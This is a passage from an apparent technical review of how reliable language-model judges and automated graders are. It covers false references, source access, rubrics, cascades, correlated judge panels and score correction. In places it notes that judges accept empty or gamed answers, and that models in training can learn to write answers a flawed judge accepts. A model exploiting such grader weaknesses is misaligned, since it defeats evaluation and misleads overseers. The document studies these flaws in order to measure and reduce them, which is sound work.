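| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% |

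After the swap, GPT-4o rejected most answers that matched the swapped reference and most true answers that contradicted it. Llama-3.3-70B often did the opposite of what its instructions required, rejecting 70% of the first kind and accepting 58% of the second. Plausible swaps caused smaller drops than random ones. On SciQ, GPT-4o lost 22 points with plausible swaps and 49 with random ones.

Several results suggest that the judges were relying on their own knowledge. Accuracy dropped more when the swapped-in name belonged to a famous person, and less when the question was about fast-changing facts. Another test used questions where the judge's own answer disagreed with the original reference, and made the judge's answer the swapped reference. The difference in accuracy almost disappeared.

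That last result is also somewhat reassuring, because the judge graded those questions about as accurately with the original references, which all contradicted its own answers, as with references that agreed. Judges may therefore override a reference mainly when it looks clearly false, as most randomly swapped references would, and follow it when they are less confident.

The study counts a verdict as correct if it follows the reference, even though the swapped references are false. A judge that rejects "Bing Russell" is therefore marked wrong despite being right about *The Jungle Book*. Such a judge might do less damage when an answer key contains an error, but it is unsuitable for questions set in an invented scenario, or wherever its knowledge is wrong and the key is right. Readers of the score also can't tell which verdicts came from the key and which from the judge's memory.

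The researchers' conclusion that the problem persists in larger models holds within the older model families they tested, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B, which reasons before it answers, lost 14 points on SciQ, while the ordinary version lost 49. Training seems to matter more here than model size.

### Source material

A judge grading a summary or an answer based on documents may need to see the documents. Kumar and colleagues give an example from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from retrieved passages. A user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the model replied that the cost couldn't be determined from the passages. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave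 a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

A more capable judge would not necessarily have done better without the passages. In a second case, the passages might really not mention a cost, and the same reply would be correct. A judge given only the reply gets the same input in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. If it accepts the reply with probability q, its false acceptance rate α on such pairs is q and its false rejection rate β is 1 − q. Its balanced accuracy is then 50%, whatever q is and however capable the judge.

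Kumar and colleagues connect this argument to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that processing an input can't add information about its source. A judge can sometimes supply missing information itself, since it may have learned a public fact that no document in the prompt states, but it can't determine what a particular set of retrieved passages contained without seeing them.

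Kumar and colleagues had three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) assess 1,100 claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The judges' balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without the document, only a little better than chance, and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. The worst judge with the document beat the best judge without it by nearly 19 percentage points.

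Showing the judge the source did not always help. For model-written summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%, perhaps because the judge couldn't find the relevant passage. For translations from English into two other languages, showing the judge the English source reduced the share of errors it found by 7 to 11 percentage points.

All three authors work at a company, Hosho. Much of their theory failed when they tested it. They wrote down specific predictions before running the experiments, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the criteria they had set, although 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the numerical predictions they derived from the theory failed. They also kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they made them. The predicted large difference between judges with and without the source did hold,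 and it doesn't depend on the rest of the theory.

### A reference beside the source

A source document and a reference answer each help a judge, but providing both did not work best on news summaries. Kumar and colleagues gave sentences from machine-written summaries to Gemini 2.5 Flash and varied the other material in the prompt. The reference was a human-written summary of the same article. The table shows the results converted to the rates used throughout this report.

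| Judge also saw | Wrong sentences accepted (α) | Correct sentences rejected (β) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 80% | 56.5% |
| Reference summary | about 5% | 85% | 55.2% |
| Article | 16% | 31% | 76.9% |
| Article and reference summary | 7% | 70% | 61.8% |

Adding the reference to the prompt removed about three-quarters of the benefit of including the article. The judge accepted fewer wrong sentences only because it rejected most sentences, whether right or wrong.

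The likely reason is that an article can have many good summaries. Suppose an article reports that a fire injured three people and closed a school. If the reference mentions only the injuries and the model's summary mentions only the school, a judge that relies on the reference will reject a true sentence. Kumar and colleagues suggest that judges rely on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article, but they did not test this.

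Two repeat runs gave nearly the same results, but every run used the same judge and the same set of summaries. The scoring also relied on a small language model to decide whether the judge's complaint referred to the sentence in question, and this step can greatly affect the results. On RAGTruth, giving the judge the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91% when the small model did the matching, but lowered it from 95% to 92% under a stricter rule based on quoted text. For the news summaries, the judge did slightly worse with only the reference than with neither the reference nor the source, under both scoring methods.

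Questions with a single right answer gave the opposite result. On HaluEval QA, the judge's balanced accuracy was 64.5% with just the question and answer, 85.2% when it also had the supporting text, and 91.9% when it had the reference answer instead. Adding the reference to the supporting text raised balanced accuracy by about 5 points. Some of the reference's advantage comes from the dataset's design, because correct answers repeat the reference. But the judge also caught slightly more invented answers with the reference (88%) than with the supporting text (85%).

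Disagreement with the reference is evidence of an error when the reference is the only acceptable answer, but it may not be when the reference is one of many. In the second case, the judge's instructions need to explain that a different answer can also be correct.

### How much source the judge needs

A judge can raise more false complaints when given the wrong source than when given none. In another experiment on RAGTruth, Kumar and colleagues replaced the passages with ones from an unrelated item. The judge then raised an average of 20.9 complaints about each error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no passages and 7.5 when it had the right ones. Retrieving the wrong document may therefore cause a judge to reject more correct answers.

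Irrelevant text did much less harm when the right source was also present. Placing the source among two to ten unrelated documents reduced the share of errors the judge found by only 2 to 5 percentage points. The judge found 90.8% of the errors when it saw only the three sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text, compared with 92.7% when it saw the whole text. False complaints rose from 3.4 to 3.7 per error-free answer. This shortcut works only if the right sentences are selected. When the judge saw everything except those sentences, false complaints nearly tripled.

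Omitting material from a judge's prompt does further damage if a model uses the judge's feedback to revise its work. In one experiment, models wrote responses to instructions with requirements that code could check, such as a length limit. The responses met 84% of the requirements at first, and 87% after the models revised them without feedback. When the models instead revised with feedback from a judge that saw only the response, the share fell to 70%. With feedback from a judge that also saw the instruction, it was 88%, barely better than with no feedback.

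Judges are rarely given only the response. A more realistic judge is also given the user's request, but not the requirements in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to a model. On a subset of 300 responses, feedback from such a judge lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points, two-thirds as much as feedback from the judge given only the response. A judge can check whether an output follows a rule only if the rule is in its prompt.

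### The rubric

Marking schemes for individual problems made judges of olympiad proofs much more accurate, as described earlier. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study done at the research organization RAND, tested whether more detailed rubrics and more elaborate prompts help further. It used five language models to score four kinds of expert-graded text: argumentative essays, long answers about biology, work on a DNA task, and responses to attempts to make a model behave harmfully.

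They compared five ways of using a rubric:

- The **single rubric** method puts the whole rubric in one prompt.
- The **list-of-items** method presents the criteria as separate items.
- **Criteria decomposition** breaks the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria.
- **Metaprompting** has a language model refine the rubric first.
- **DSPy prompt optimization** uses software to improve the prompt automatically on example data.

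The single rubric did best, reducing the average distance between the judge's score and the expert's by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scoring scale compared with baseline judges. Criteria decomposition consistently did worse than simpler methods. Metaprompting and DSPy also did poorly, often because they added noise or fitted the prompt too closely to artificial examples. Listing the items separately sometimes seemed to help small models or tasks with many criteria, but it had no consistent advantage.

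Some of the 9 to 25 point improvement probably came from using a better judge rather than from rubric design, since the baselines included Prometheus, an open model built for judging, and GPT-4.1 Nano, a very small model. The comparison among the five methods is more informative, and it suggests that a developer should try the plain rubric first and add complexity only if it improves agreement with experts on the actual task. In a small pilot, the best single-rubric judge matched or beat people without expertise at less than a thousandth of the cost. Dev and colleagues still advise checking a judge against experts before using it.

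An average distance doesn't show whether a judge is lenient or harsh. Kumar and colleagues measured the two kinds of error separately on 166 RAGTruth answers, varying whether the prompt included the question, the source and a list of specific requirements. They averaged each part's effect over every order of adding the three parts. The source accounted for the entire increase in errors found, 32 percentage points. The requirements did the most to prevent false complaints, removing 3.6 per error-free answer, while the question helped with neither. They ran this analysis after a broader prediction had failed, so the result needs a new test. But the division makes sense, because the requirements define what counts as an error and the source provides the evidence of one.

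A longer list, with 25 error types, raised the share of violations the judge found in responses to instructions by 7.7 percentage points, but it also raised the false alarm rate by 19 points. A long list of possible errors may encourage a judge to report errors that aren't there.

### Asking the judge to reason first

Developers often ask a judge to reason step by step before giving a verdict. Zhao and colleagues tested this on the empty answers with four judges. They also had each judge grade every answer five times and took the majority verdict, so the results show the combined effect of reasoning and voting. Each cell gives the average share of empty answers accepted before and after both changes.

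| Question set | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51% → 5% | 9% → 35% | 66% → 43% | 55% → 31% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62% → 35% | 15% → 24% | 77% → 67% | 83% → 48% |
| GSM8K | 88% → 96% | 13% → 88% | 83% → 97% | 79% → 78% |
| MATH | 79% → 81% | 22% → 52% | 88% → 83% | 86% → 43% |
| AIME | 54% → 38% | 4% → 4% | 89% → 57% | 82% → 8% |

The effect of reasoning depended on both the judge and the questions. Llama-3-8B almost stopped accepting empty answers on AIME, while Qwen2.5-7B went from accepting 13% to accepting 88% on GSM8K, which has the easiest mathematics questions in the test. A judge that reasons may be more likely to solve these questions correctly, see that its own solution matches the reference, and attribute that match to the empty answer. This explanation would fit the finding that removing the question almost eliminated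 the problem on GSM8K, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test reasoning without the question.

*Judging Against the Reference* tested reasoning on GPT-4o and found a similarly mixed effect. With plausible swaps, reasoning helped the judge follow the false reference. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, the loss of accuracy shrank from 10.9 to 2.3 points. With random swaps on SciQ, the loss grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points. A majority vote over several reasoned verdicts made little further difference, which suggests reasoning caused most of the change.

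The researchers also read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict on a random swap into an incorrect one. In all 50, the judge had explicitly overruled the reference. In the *Jungle Book* example, it wrote that the reference was wrong and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then rejected the answer that matched the reference. Reasoning gave the judge more opportunity to compare the answer with the reference, but also to dispute the reference itself.

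These judges did not reason unless asked. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B, which was trained to reason, followed swapped references much better than the ordinary version. Results from adding "think step by step" to an older model's prompt are therefore a poor guide to how current reasoning models behave.

What the judge has to write also affects its verdict. When Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to restate the source before checking summaries against it, the judge's balanced accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.5%, even though most of the restatements were faithful. They got better results by numbering the sentences of the source and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint. False complaints fell from 3.4 to 2.9 per error-free answer, while the share of errors the judge found fell by only half a percentage point. A citation also lets a person or a program check the complaint against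 the source.

### Wording, order and length

Two prompts can contain the same information and still produce different verdicts. *Judging Against the Reference* compared several wordings using GPT-4o. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the judge lost when a randomly swapped reference replaced the true one. A smaller number means the judge followed the reference more closely.

| Prompt | NQ-Open (search questions) | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA (questions on current facts) |
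|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard template | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| Told to use only the reference | 22.5 | 34.1 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| Given examples with swapped references | 33.3 | 49.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| A template from earlier research | 34.0 | 74.3 | 42.9 | 45.0 |

The firmer instruction helped on all four sets, but most of the problem remained. Showing the judge worked examples of the situation helped little. The template from earlier research did much worse than the standard one on three of the sets, by nearly 26 points on SciQ. Both are established templates for grading answers to questions, and a developer who picked one without testing would have no reason to expect such a difference.

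Wording also changed how strict a judge was in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues. Given the same instruction, the judge wrongly flagged 55.3% of the satisfied constraints when asked whether a response was good, but 40.5% when asked whether it satisfied every constraint in the instruction. A question about overall quality doesn't specify a standard, so the judge may apply a stricter one than the task requires. However, the more precise question did not lead to better revisions when models acted on the judge's report.

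Swapped references are an extreme test, and wording probably matters less when strong judges do ordinary grading. The 2026 judges that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested usually agreed even when their prompts differed. Two teams measured different accuracies for GPT-4o, an older model, on the harder cases in VerifyBench-Hard, which suggests that the setup probably mattered more there.

A prompt can also contain a claim about the answer. Yeadon and colleagues told judges that a wrong physics answer was correct, and the judges often accepted this claim, unlike a false reference. This may be because judges are less confident in their own answers to hard physics questions than to questions about *The Jungle Book*.

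The order of answers matters mainly when a judge compares two of them. Zhao and colleagues cite research showing that order can change which answer a judge prefers. In another study they cite, inserting "wait, let me think about it" between two answers made reasoning models favor the second. A grader that accepts or rejects one output at a time avoids this problem, but it can still be biased by how an answer is presented. *Judging Against the Reference* cites studies in which judges favored answers that were longer, well formatted, or free of expressed uncertainty. Most of this work measured preferences, so it doesn't show how often such features make a judge accept a wrong answer.

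A developer can measure this sensitivity without labeling any answers. If a judge accepts an answer under one wording of the instructions and rejects it under an equivalent wording, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. The same is true if the verdict changes when someone reformats the answer or pads it with irrelevant text, as long as the task doesn't restrict format or length. The judge's average error rate across two equivalent prompts is therefore at least half the share of verdicts that differ between them. If 10% differ, the average error rate is at least 5%. The true rate could be much higher, because a judge can also make the same mistake under every wording.

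## Combining graders

Rule matchers mostly err by rejecting right answers, while weak judges often err by accepting wrong ones. When a developer uses both, the rule for handling their disagreements largely determines which kind of error the combined grader makes.

### Accepting on one verdict or requiring both

Let the first grader's error rates be α₁ and β₁ and the second's α₂ and β₂. Suppose that the errors are independent, so that one grader's mistakes are no more common on outputs the other has misjudged. If the combined grader accepts whenever either grader accepts, it rejects a right output only when both do:

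- β = β₁β₂
- α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)

If it accepts only when both graders accept, the formulas swap:

- α = α₁α₂
- β = 1 − (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)

The table applies these formulas to the rule matcher from this report's first example and a judge with invented error rates. The model again answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 right.

| | Matcher alone | Judge alone | Either accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
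| α | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0595 | 0.0005 |
| β | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.028 | 0.312 |
| Right answers accepted, of 300 | 258 | 240 | 292 | 206 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 700 | 7 | 35 | 42 | fewer than 1 |
| Reported score (true score 30%) | 26.5% | 27.5% | 33.3% | 20.7% |

Accepting an answer when either the matcher or the judge accepts it recovers 34 right answers that the matcher missed, but it also accepts 35 more wrong ones, so total mistakes barely change, from 49 to 50. For a strong model with 900 right answers, the same combination cuts mistakes from 127 to 31, because there are few wrong answers for the judge to accept.

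Correlated errors change the size of these effects but never their direction. Combining guarantees doesn't require independent errors either. If two graders are both sound, accepting an output when either one accepts it is still sound and may be more complete. If both must accept, the combination is sound as long as one of them is, which is why checking a Lean proof with several kernels helps even if most of them have bugs.

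### A judge behind a rule matcher

A cascade saves computation by sending the judge only the answers that the matcher rejects. The final verdicts are the same as if both graded every answer and acceptance by either were enough. The first pair of formulas holds exactly, even for correlated errors, if α₂ and β₂ are the judge's error rates on the answers it receives.

Huang and colleagues built a cascade from Math-Verify and a small judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The table shows the cascade's results on answers from the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family as the judge.

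| Question set | Matcher: precision | Matcher: recall | Judge alone: recall | Cascade: precision | Cascade: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 99.9% | 95.1% | 78.0% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| DeepScaleR | 99.5% | 93.5% | 77.4% | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| ORZ-Math | 99.7% | 95.3% | 76.9% | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 98.8% | 87.7% | 72.1% | 95.4% | 90.3% |

The cascade raised recall by about 3 percentage points and kept precision above 98% on every set except Skywork-OR1. The judge alone missed more than a fifth of the right answers, which Huang and colleagues attribute to small models overthinking simple cases. In the cascade, the matcher accepts most of those cases before they reach the judge, so even a poor judge can be useful as a second grader.

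Huang and colleagues also used each grader to train Qwen2.5-7B. The model trained with the cascade averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the one trained with the matcher alone. Training with the cascade took 25.7% longer. Each score comes from the best checkpoint of a single run, so some of the difference in scores could be due to chance.

The same data show that real graders' errors are far from independent. On DeepScaleR, Math-Verify's recall was 93.5% and that of another judge, Qwen2.5-7B, was 93.8%. If their errors were independent, a cascade of the two would miss only 0.4% of right answers, but it missed 2.6%. The judge missed about 6% of all right answers, but about 40% of those that Math-Verify had rejected, because both graders tend to miss answers in an unusual form. A developer who measures a judge on ordinary answers will therefore overestimate the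 cascade's recall.

Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, for this second position. It takes the question, the reference and the answer as input and outputs only "True" or "False". It runs when Prime Verifier, the rule matcher in their audit, rejects an answer, and it adds 6% overhead to training. A version that wrote an analysis first did about equally well, but training with it took 54 hours instead of 19.

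Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.7% on HardVerify-Math when trained with TinyV in the cascade, compared with 58.6% when trained with Prime Verifier alone. Xu and colleagues built this benchmark from 250 questions whose answers are hard to match by rule, so one would expect the largest gain there. The average across four benchmarks rose by only 2.6 points, and the score on one of them, a set of AMC competition problems, fell slightly.

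In a cascade, the matcher can't prevent the judge's false acceptances, because every wrong answer the matcher rejects then goes to the judge. These include answers a model has learned to write during training because the judge accepts them.

Xu and colleagues counted an answer as wrongly rejected by Prime Verifier only if two language models agreed that it was correct. This rule suited their purpose, since a wrong answer labeled correct would have taught TinyV to accept wrong answers. But it can also miss correct answers, so the true number of false rejections may be higher than they reported.

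### Nine judges with two votes' worth of information

Developers also combine judges by majority vote. If each judge is right more often than not and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On three of the four tasks, the judges had to reason about short texts, for example by deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. On the fourth task, RewardBench, the judges had to decide which of two responses was better.

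To count effective votes, Kohli recorded for each judge which items it got wrong, calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges, and took the average, φ. The number of effective votes from k judges is then

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

This formula comes from survey sampling. Averaging k independent measurements divides the variance by k. If every pair has correlation φ, averaging divides the variance by only the smaller factor given in the formula. On the main task, MNLI, φ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / 4.13 = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/φ, about 2.6.

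| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel never beat its best member by more than 0.2 points. This comparison favors the single judge, because identifying the best one requires knowing the right answers. The last column comes from a simulation with each judge's measured error rates, and the panel's shortfall from it is better evidence of how much the shared errors lowered its score.

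On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas judges with independent errors would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, because errors were almost as correlated between model families (0.39) as within them (0.44). The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation.

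Some of the shared "errors" on the first three tasks may be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't choose. But RewardBench has fixed answers and gave the fewest effective votes, so ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors. The judges are also older models, and none of the tasks involved grading an answer against a reference.

Requiring judges to agree gives much less protection against wrong outputs when their errors are correlated. Suppose two judges each accept 5% of wrong outputs. If they are independent, both accept only 0.25%. If their verdicts on wrong outputs have a correlation of 0.39, as errors did on MNLI, both accept about 2.1%, more than eight times as many. This fits the earlier result for olympiad proofs, where human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that three judges all accepted.

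### Correcting for what judges share

Kohli also tried replacing the majority vote with other ways of combining verdicts, such as giving accurate judges more weight. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and the performance predicted for independent judges. Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the judges' verdicts and that no method of combining them can solve it.

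*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports more success. Its method treats each judge's score as a mixture of the output's true quality and other influences that several judges share, such as a preference for long answers. It estimates these influences from the pattern of scores, without ground-truth labels, and then tries to remove them.

Combining two judges' scores can remove a bias they share if the judges weight it differently. Suppose one judge's score is quality plus length, and another's is quality plus twice the length. The average of the two still depends on length, but doubling the first score and subtracting the second leaves only quality. If both judges gave length the same weight, no combination of their scores could separate it from quality.

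CARE's largest improvement was on UltraFeedback, a set of rated model responses, where its average error was 26.8% lower than that of a majority vote. But the majority vote did badly there, and CARE's error was only about 8% lower than that of the best competing method. One of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method on five of the six datasets that called for a classification or preference. Neither version was reliably better than the other. On one dataset, the first version scored 54% and the second 70%, while the majority vote scored 63%.

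Kohli argues that CARE faces the same limit, because judges from the same family were hardly more alike than judges from different families. Kohli did not test this on CARE. The finding rules out model family as the main shared influence, but judges from every family could share a preference for long answers. The two studies also differ in ways that favor CARE. CARE used 11 to 20 small judges that gave numerical scores, which contain more information than a label, and its main comparisons leave out the best single judge.

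CARE did help against the empty answers described earlier, but not reliably. A majority of its judges accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67% of the time, and CARE reduced this to zero. For "Solution", it reduced the rate only from 56% to 37%.

### Code for some requirements, a model for the rest

Different graders can also check different requirements of a single task. For example, an instruction might ask for a cheerful text about education in exactly 200 words. Code can count the words reliably, but judging the tone takes a language model.

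Su and colleagues built a grader called NSVIF on this principle. A language model lists the requirements in an instruction and writes a logical formula for how they combine, for example when only one of two has to hold. It then writes a Python check for each requirement that code can handle and a short judging prompt for each of the others. Finally, Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, combines the results into one verdict.

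They tested it on 820 pieces of writing, of which 391 followed their instructions and 429 did not. The table gives the counts and resulting error rates for graders built on GPT-4.1.

| Grader | False acceptances | False rejections | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 347 | 2 | 81% | 0.5% |
| Judge with an optimized reasoning prompt | 41 | 173 | 10% | 44% |
| NSVIF with a model checking every requirement | 81 | 49 | 19% | 13% |
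| Full NSVIF | 23 | 18 | 5% | 5% |

The plain judge accepted most of the faulty texts, often because it estimated the word count instead of counting. A better prompt mainly traded false acceptances for false rejections. Splitting the instruction into separate requirements reduced total errors, and checking each with code where possible reduced them much further. The test suits this approach because code can check eight of its ten types of requirement.

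All 23 of NSVIF's false acceptances occurred because GPT-4.1 changed the text while copying it into the checking program, and the changed version met the requirements. Having the program read the original text directly should prevent this. Of the 18 false rejections, 12 came from the model's judgments on matters such as tone.

The method also needs a model that can divide the work correctly. With GPT-4o-mini, NSVIF did worse than a plain judge because the model put requirements in the wrong category for 508 of the 820 instructions. For example, it would check whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education".

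A developer with labeled examples can instead search for a good set of checks. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's method searches for one to six Python checks, all of which correct outputs should pass, and penalizes each extra check. Unlike the function-calling checks described earlier, the checks Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for an instruction-following benchmark also worked on another model's outputs, with an F1 score of 79.5, compared with 81.5 on the outputs used in the search.

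### A majority vote that needs a proof

Some training methods use no reference answers. Instead, the model attempts each problem several times, and the most common answer is rewarded. Because these votes all come from one model, they are far from independent, and training can reinforce a popular mistake. In *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the model makes eight attempts, and those that gave the most common answer earn the full reward only if an automated system can state that answer formally and prove it in Lean. Checking only one answer per problem limits the computation needed.

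Both conditions must hold, so the combination would be sound if the Lean check were sound for the original problem. On the training problems, the whole Lean pipeline had a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 88.0%, while an LLM judge had lower precision (75.9%) but higher recall (96.1%). If both graded the same answers, the pipeline accepted about half as many wrong ones as the judge. Chen and colleagues attribute the pipeline's errors to the steps before the proof, such as translating the problem into Lean.

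JURY-RL also has to handle answers that Lean can't confirm, many of which may be right. If it gave no reward, the model would learn nothing from those problems, so it slightly penalizes the most common answer and favors whichever of the other answers had more support. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the three models trained this way scored 35.4%, 31.9% and 43.9%. Training with the true answers gave 35.6%, 31.5% and 43.9%, and rewarding the majority answer without a proof gave 32.6%, 30.9% and 41.4%.

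Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the majority answer when its proof failed. They report that this did worse than plain majority voting, averaging 34.2% instead of 41.4% for the largest model. But by their definitions the two schemes are identical, because both reward the majority answer whether or not Lean proves it. The difference must come from chance or from some detail of the training setup. If chance alone can move a score by 7 points, JURY-RL's smaller advantage over majority voting is also uncertain.

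## How grader errors change scores, selection and training

People use a grader's verdicts to score a benchmark, to pick one answer from many attempts, or to reward a model in training. The same error rates α and β do different amounts of damage in each case. False acceptances and false rejections partly cancel out in a score, but not in selection or training, where false acceptances are usually worse.

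### Correcting a benchmark score

Recall that if p is the true share of right answers, then

reported score = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (reported score − α) / (1 − α − β)

In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, the rule matcher gave a score of 26.5% and the judge gave 35.0%. The formula recovers the true score of 30% from both, because (0.265 − 0.01) / 0.85 and (0.35 − 0.08) / 0.90 each equal 0.30.

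The denominator, 1 − α − β, is the rate at which the grader accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Statisticians call it Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. When it is 0, the score contains no information about p.

A corrected score also needs an interval, because the estimates of α and β come from a limited number of answers that people have labeled. If those answers are separate from the benchmark, the standard error (SE) of the corrected score is approximately

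√(SE(score)² + (1 − p)² SE(α)² + p² SE(β)²) / (1 − α − β)

Suppose people measured the judge's error rates on 100 wrong and 100 right answers. The corrected score is then 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 25% to 35%. Most of the uncertainty comes from α, the error rate on wrong answers, because 70% of the answers are wrong. Grading an unlimited number of questions would shrink the margin of error only from about 5.4 to 4.2 percentage points, whereas labeling 1,000 answers of each kind would reduce it to about 3.5.

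The rates must also come from answers like the ones in the benchmark. One judge from Zhou and colleagues accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong solutions but 83% of a strong model's. If the strong model is right 80% of the time and the judge rejects 10% of its right answers, the reported score is 88.6%. Correcting that score with the weak model's α gives 97.6%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected score. Using the strong model's α gives 80%, but Youden's index is then only 0.07, so an error of one point in the reported score moves the estimate by about 14 points.

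If α and β are the same for two models and the index is positive, grader errors shrink the gap between their scores but keep the better model ahead. If the rates differ, the models can swap places:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| False rejection rate β | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| False acceptance rate α | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Reported score | 66.8% | 63.6% |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 60.0% | 63.0% |
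| Corrected with the average α of 0.125 | 63.5% | 59.8% |

The last row shows that applying the same correction to all models can leave the ranking wrong. Phind-CodeLlama and ChatGPT, which swapped ranks on HumanEval's extended tests, are a real example of this problem. Developers who compare models therefore need labeled answers from each model.

### Resampling until the grader accepts

Many systems have a model attempt a problem repeatedly and return the first answer that the grader accepts. The system discards every rejected attempt, so the chance that the answer it returns is right is the grader's precision:

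p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + α(1 − p))

If 10% of attempts are correct (p = 0.1), and the grader accepts 5% of incorrect answers and rejects 5% of correct ones (α = β = 0.05), an answer the system returns has a 68% chance of being correct. More attempts make it more likely that the system returns an answer, but they don't change this 68%.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact probability of returning a right answer within N attempts as the precision multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the chance that the grader accepts any one attempt. The table applies this formula to the same example, in which s is 0.14.

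| Attempts allowed | Right answer, perfect grader | Right answer, α = β = 0.05 | Wrong answer, α = β = 0.05 | No answer, α = β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 4.5% | 86.0% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 35.9% | 17.0% | 47.0% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 52.8% | 25.0% | 22.1% |
| 20 | 87.8% | 64.5% | 30.6% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 67.8% | 32.1% | under 0.1% |

The imperfect grader does almost as well as the perfect one with few attempts, but with 50 attempts it is nearly 32 points behind, and the system returns a wrong answer almost a third of the time.

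Halving the false-acceptance rate α raises this limit from 68% to 81%, while halving the false-rejection rate β raises it only to 68.4%. A false rejection usually just leads to another attempt, unless the grader rejects every right answer to the question.

The limit is also lower on harder questions. With the same grader, it is 95% if the model is right half the time and 16% if the model is right once in a hundred attempts. An answer that the grader accepts only after rejecting many others is therefore more likely to be wrong. If this grader accepts half of all attempts at a question, about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it accepts one in ten, about 47% are wrong. If it accepts only one in 20, all the accepted answers could be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that when experts rechecked accepted answers, the share that were wrong rose with the number of attempts the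 model had needed.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested whether a weak model can match a strong one by making more attempts. They accepted programs that passed the original HumanEval or MBPP tests, then used the extended tests to check which of these were correct. Weaker models had a larger share of incorrect programs among those accepted. For some models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could close the gap.

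On these two benchmarks and a third, CodeContests, Iyengar found that α rises as models get stronger. This is consistent with the finding about weak models, because α is the share of wrong programs that pass, while that finding is about the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model gets 20% of its programs right and the tests pass 10% of its wrong ones, while a strong model gets 90% right and the tests pass 30% of its wrong ones. If the tests pass every right program, 29% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with only 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

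Stroebl and colleagues also considered what happens when a wrong answer does harm, such as a bug that reaches users. They added 1 point for each right answer and subtracted up to 8 for each wrong one. The best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even when they subtracted nothing for computation, and for some weak models it was zero.

The limit is low because some questions are much harder for the model than others. Suppose a model is right half the time on the easy half of the questions and never on the hard half, α and β are still 0.05, and a wrong answer scores −4. The first attempt adds an average of 0.09 per question. The second has a slightly negative value, because the grader has already accepted an answer to half of the easy questions but only 5% of the hard ones, so most of the remaining questions are ones the model can't answer.

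### Stricter graders and better choices

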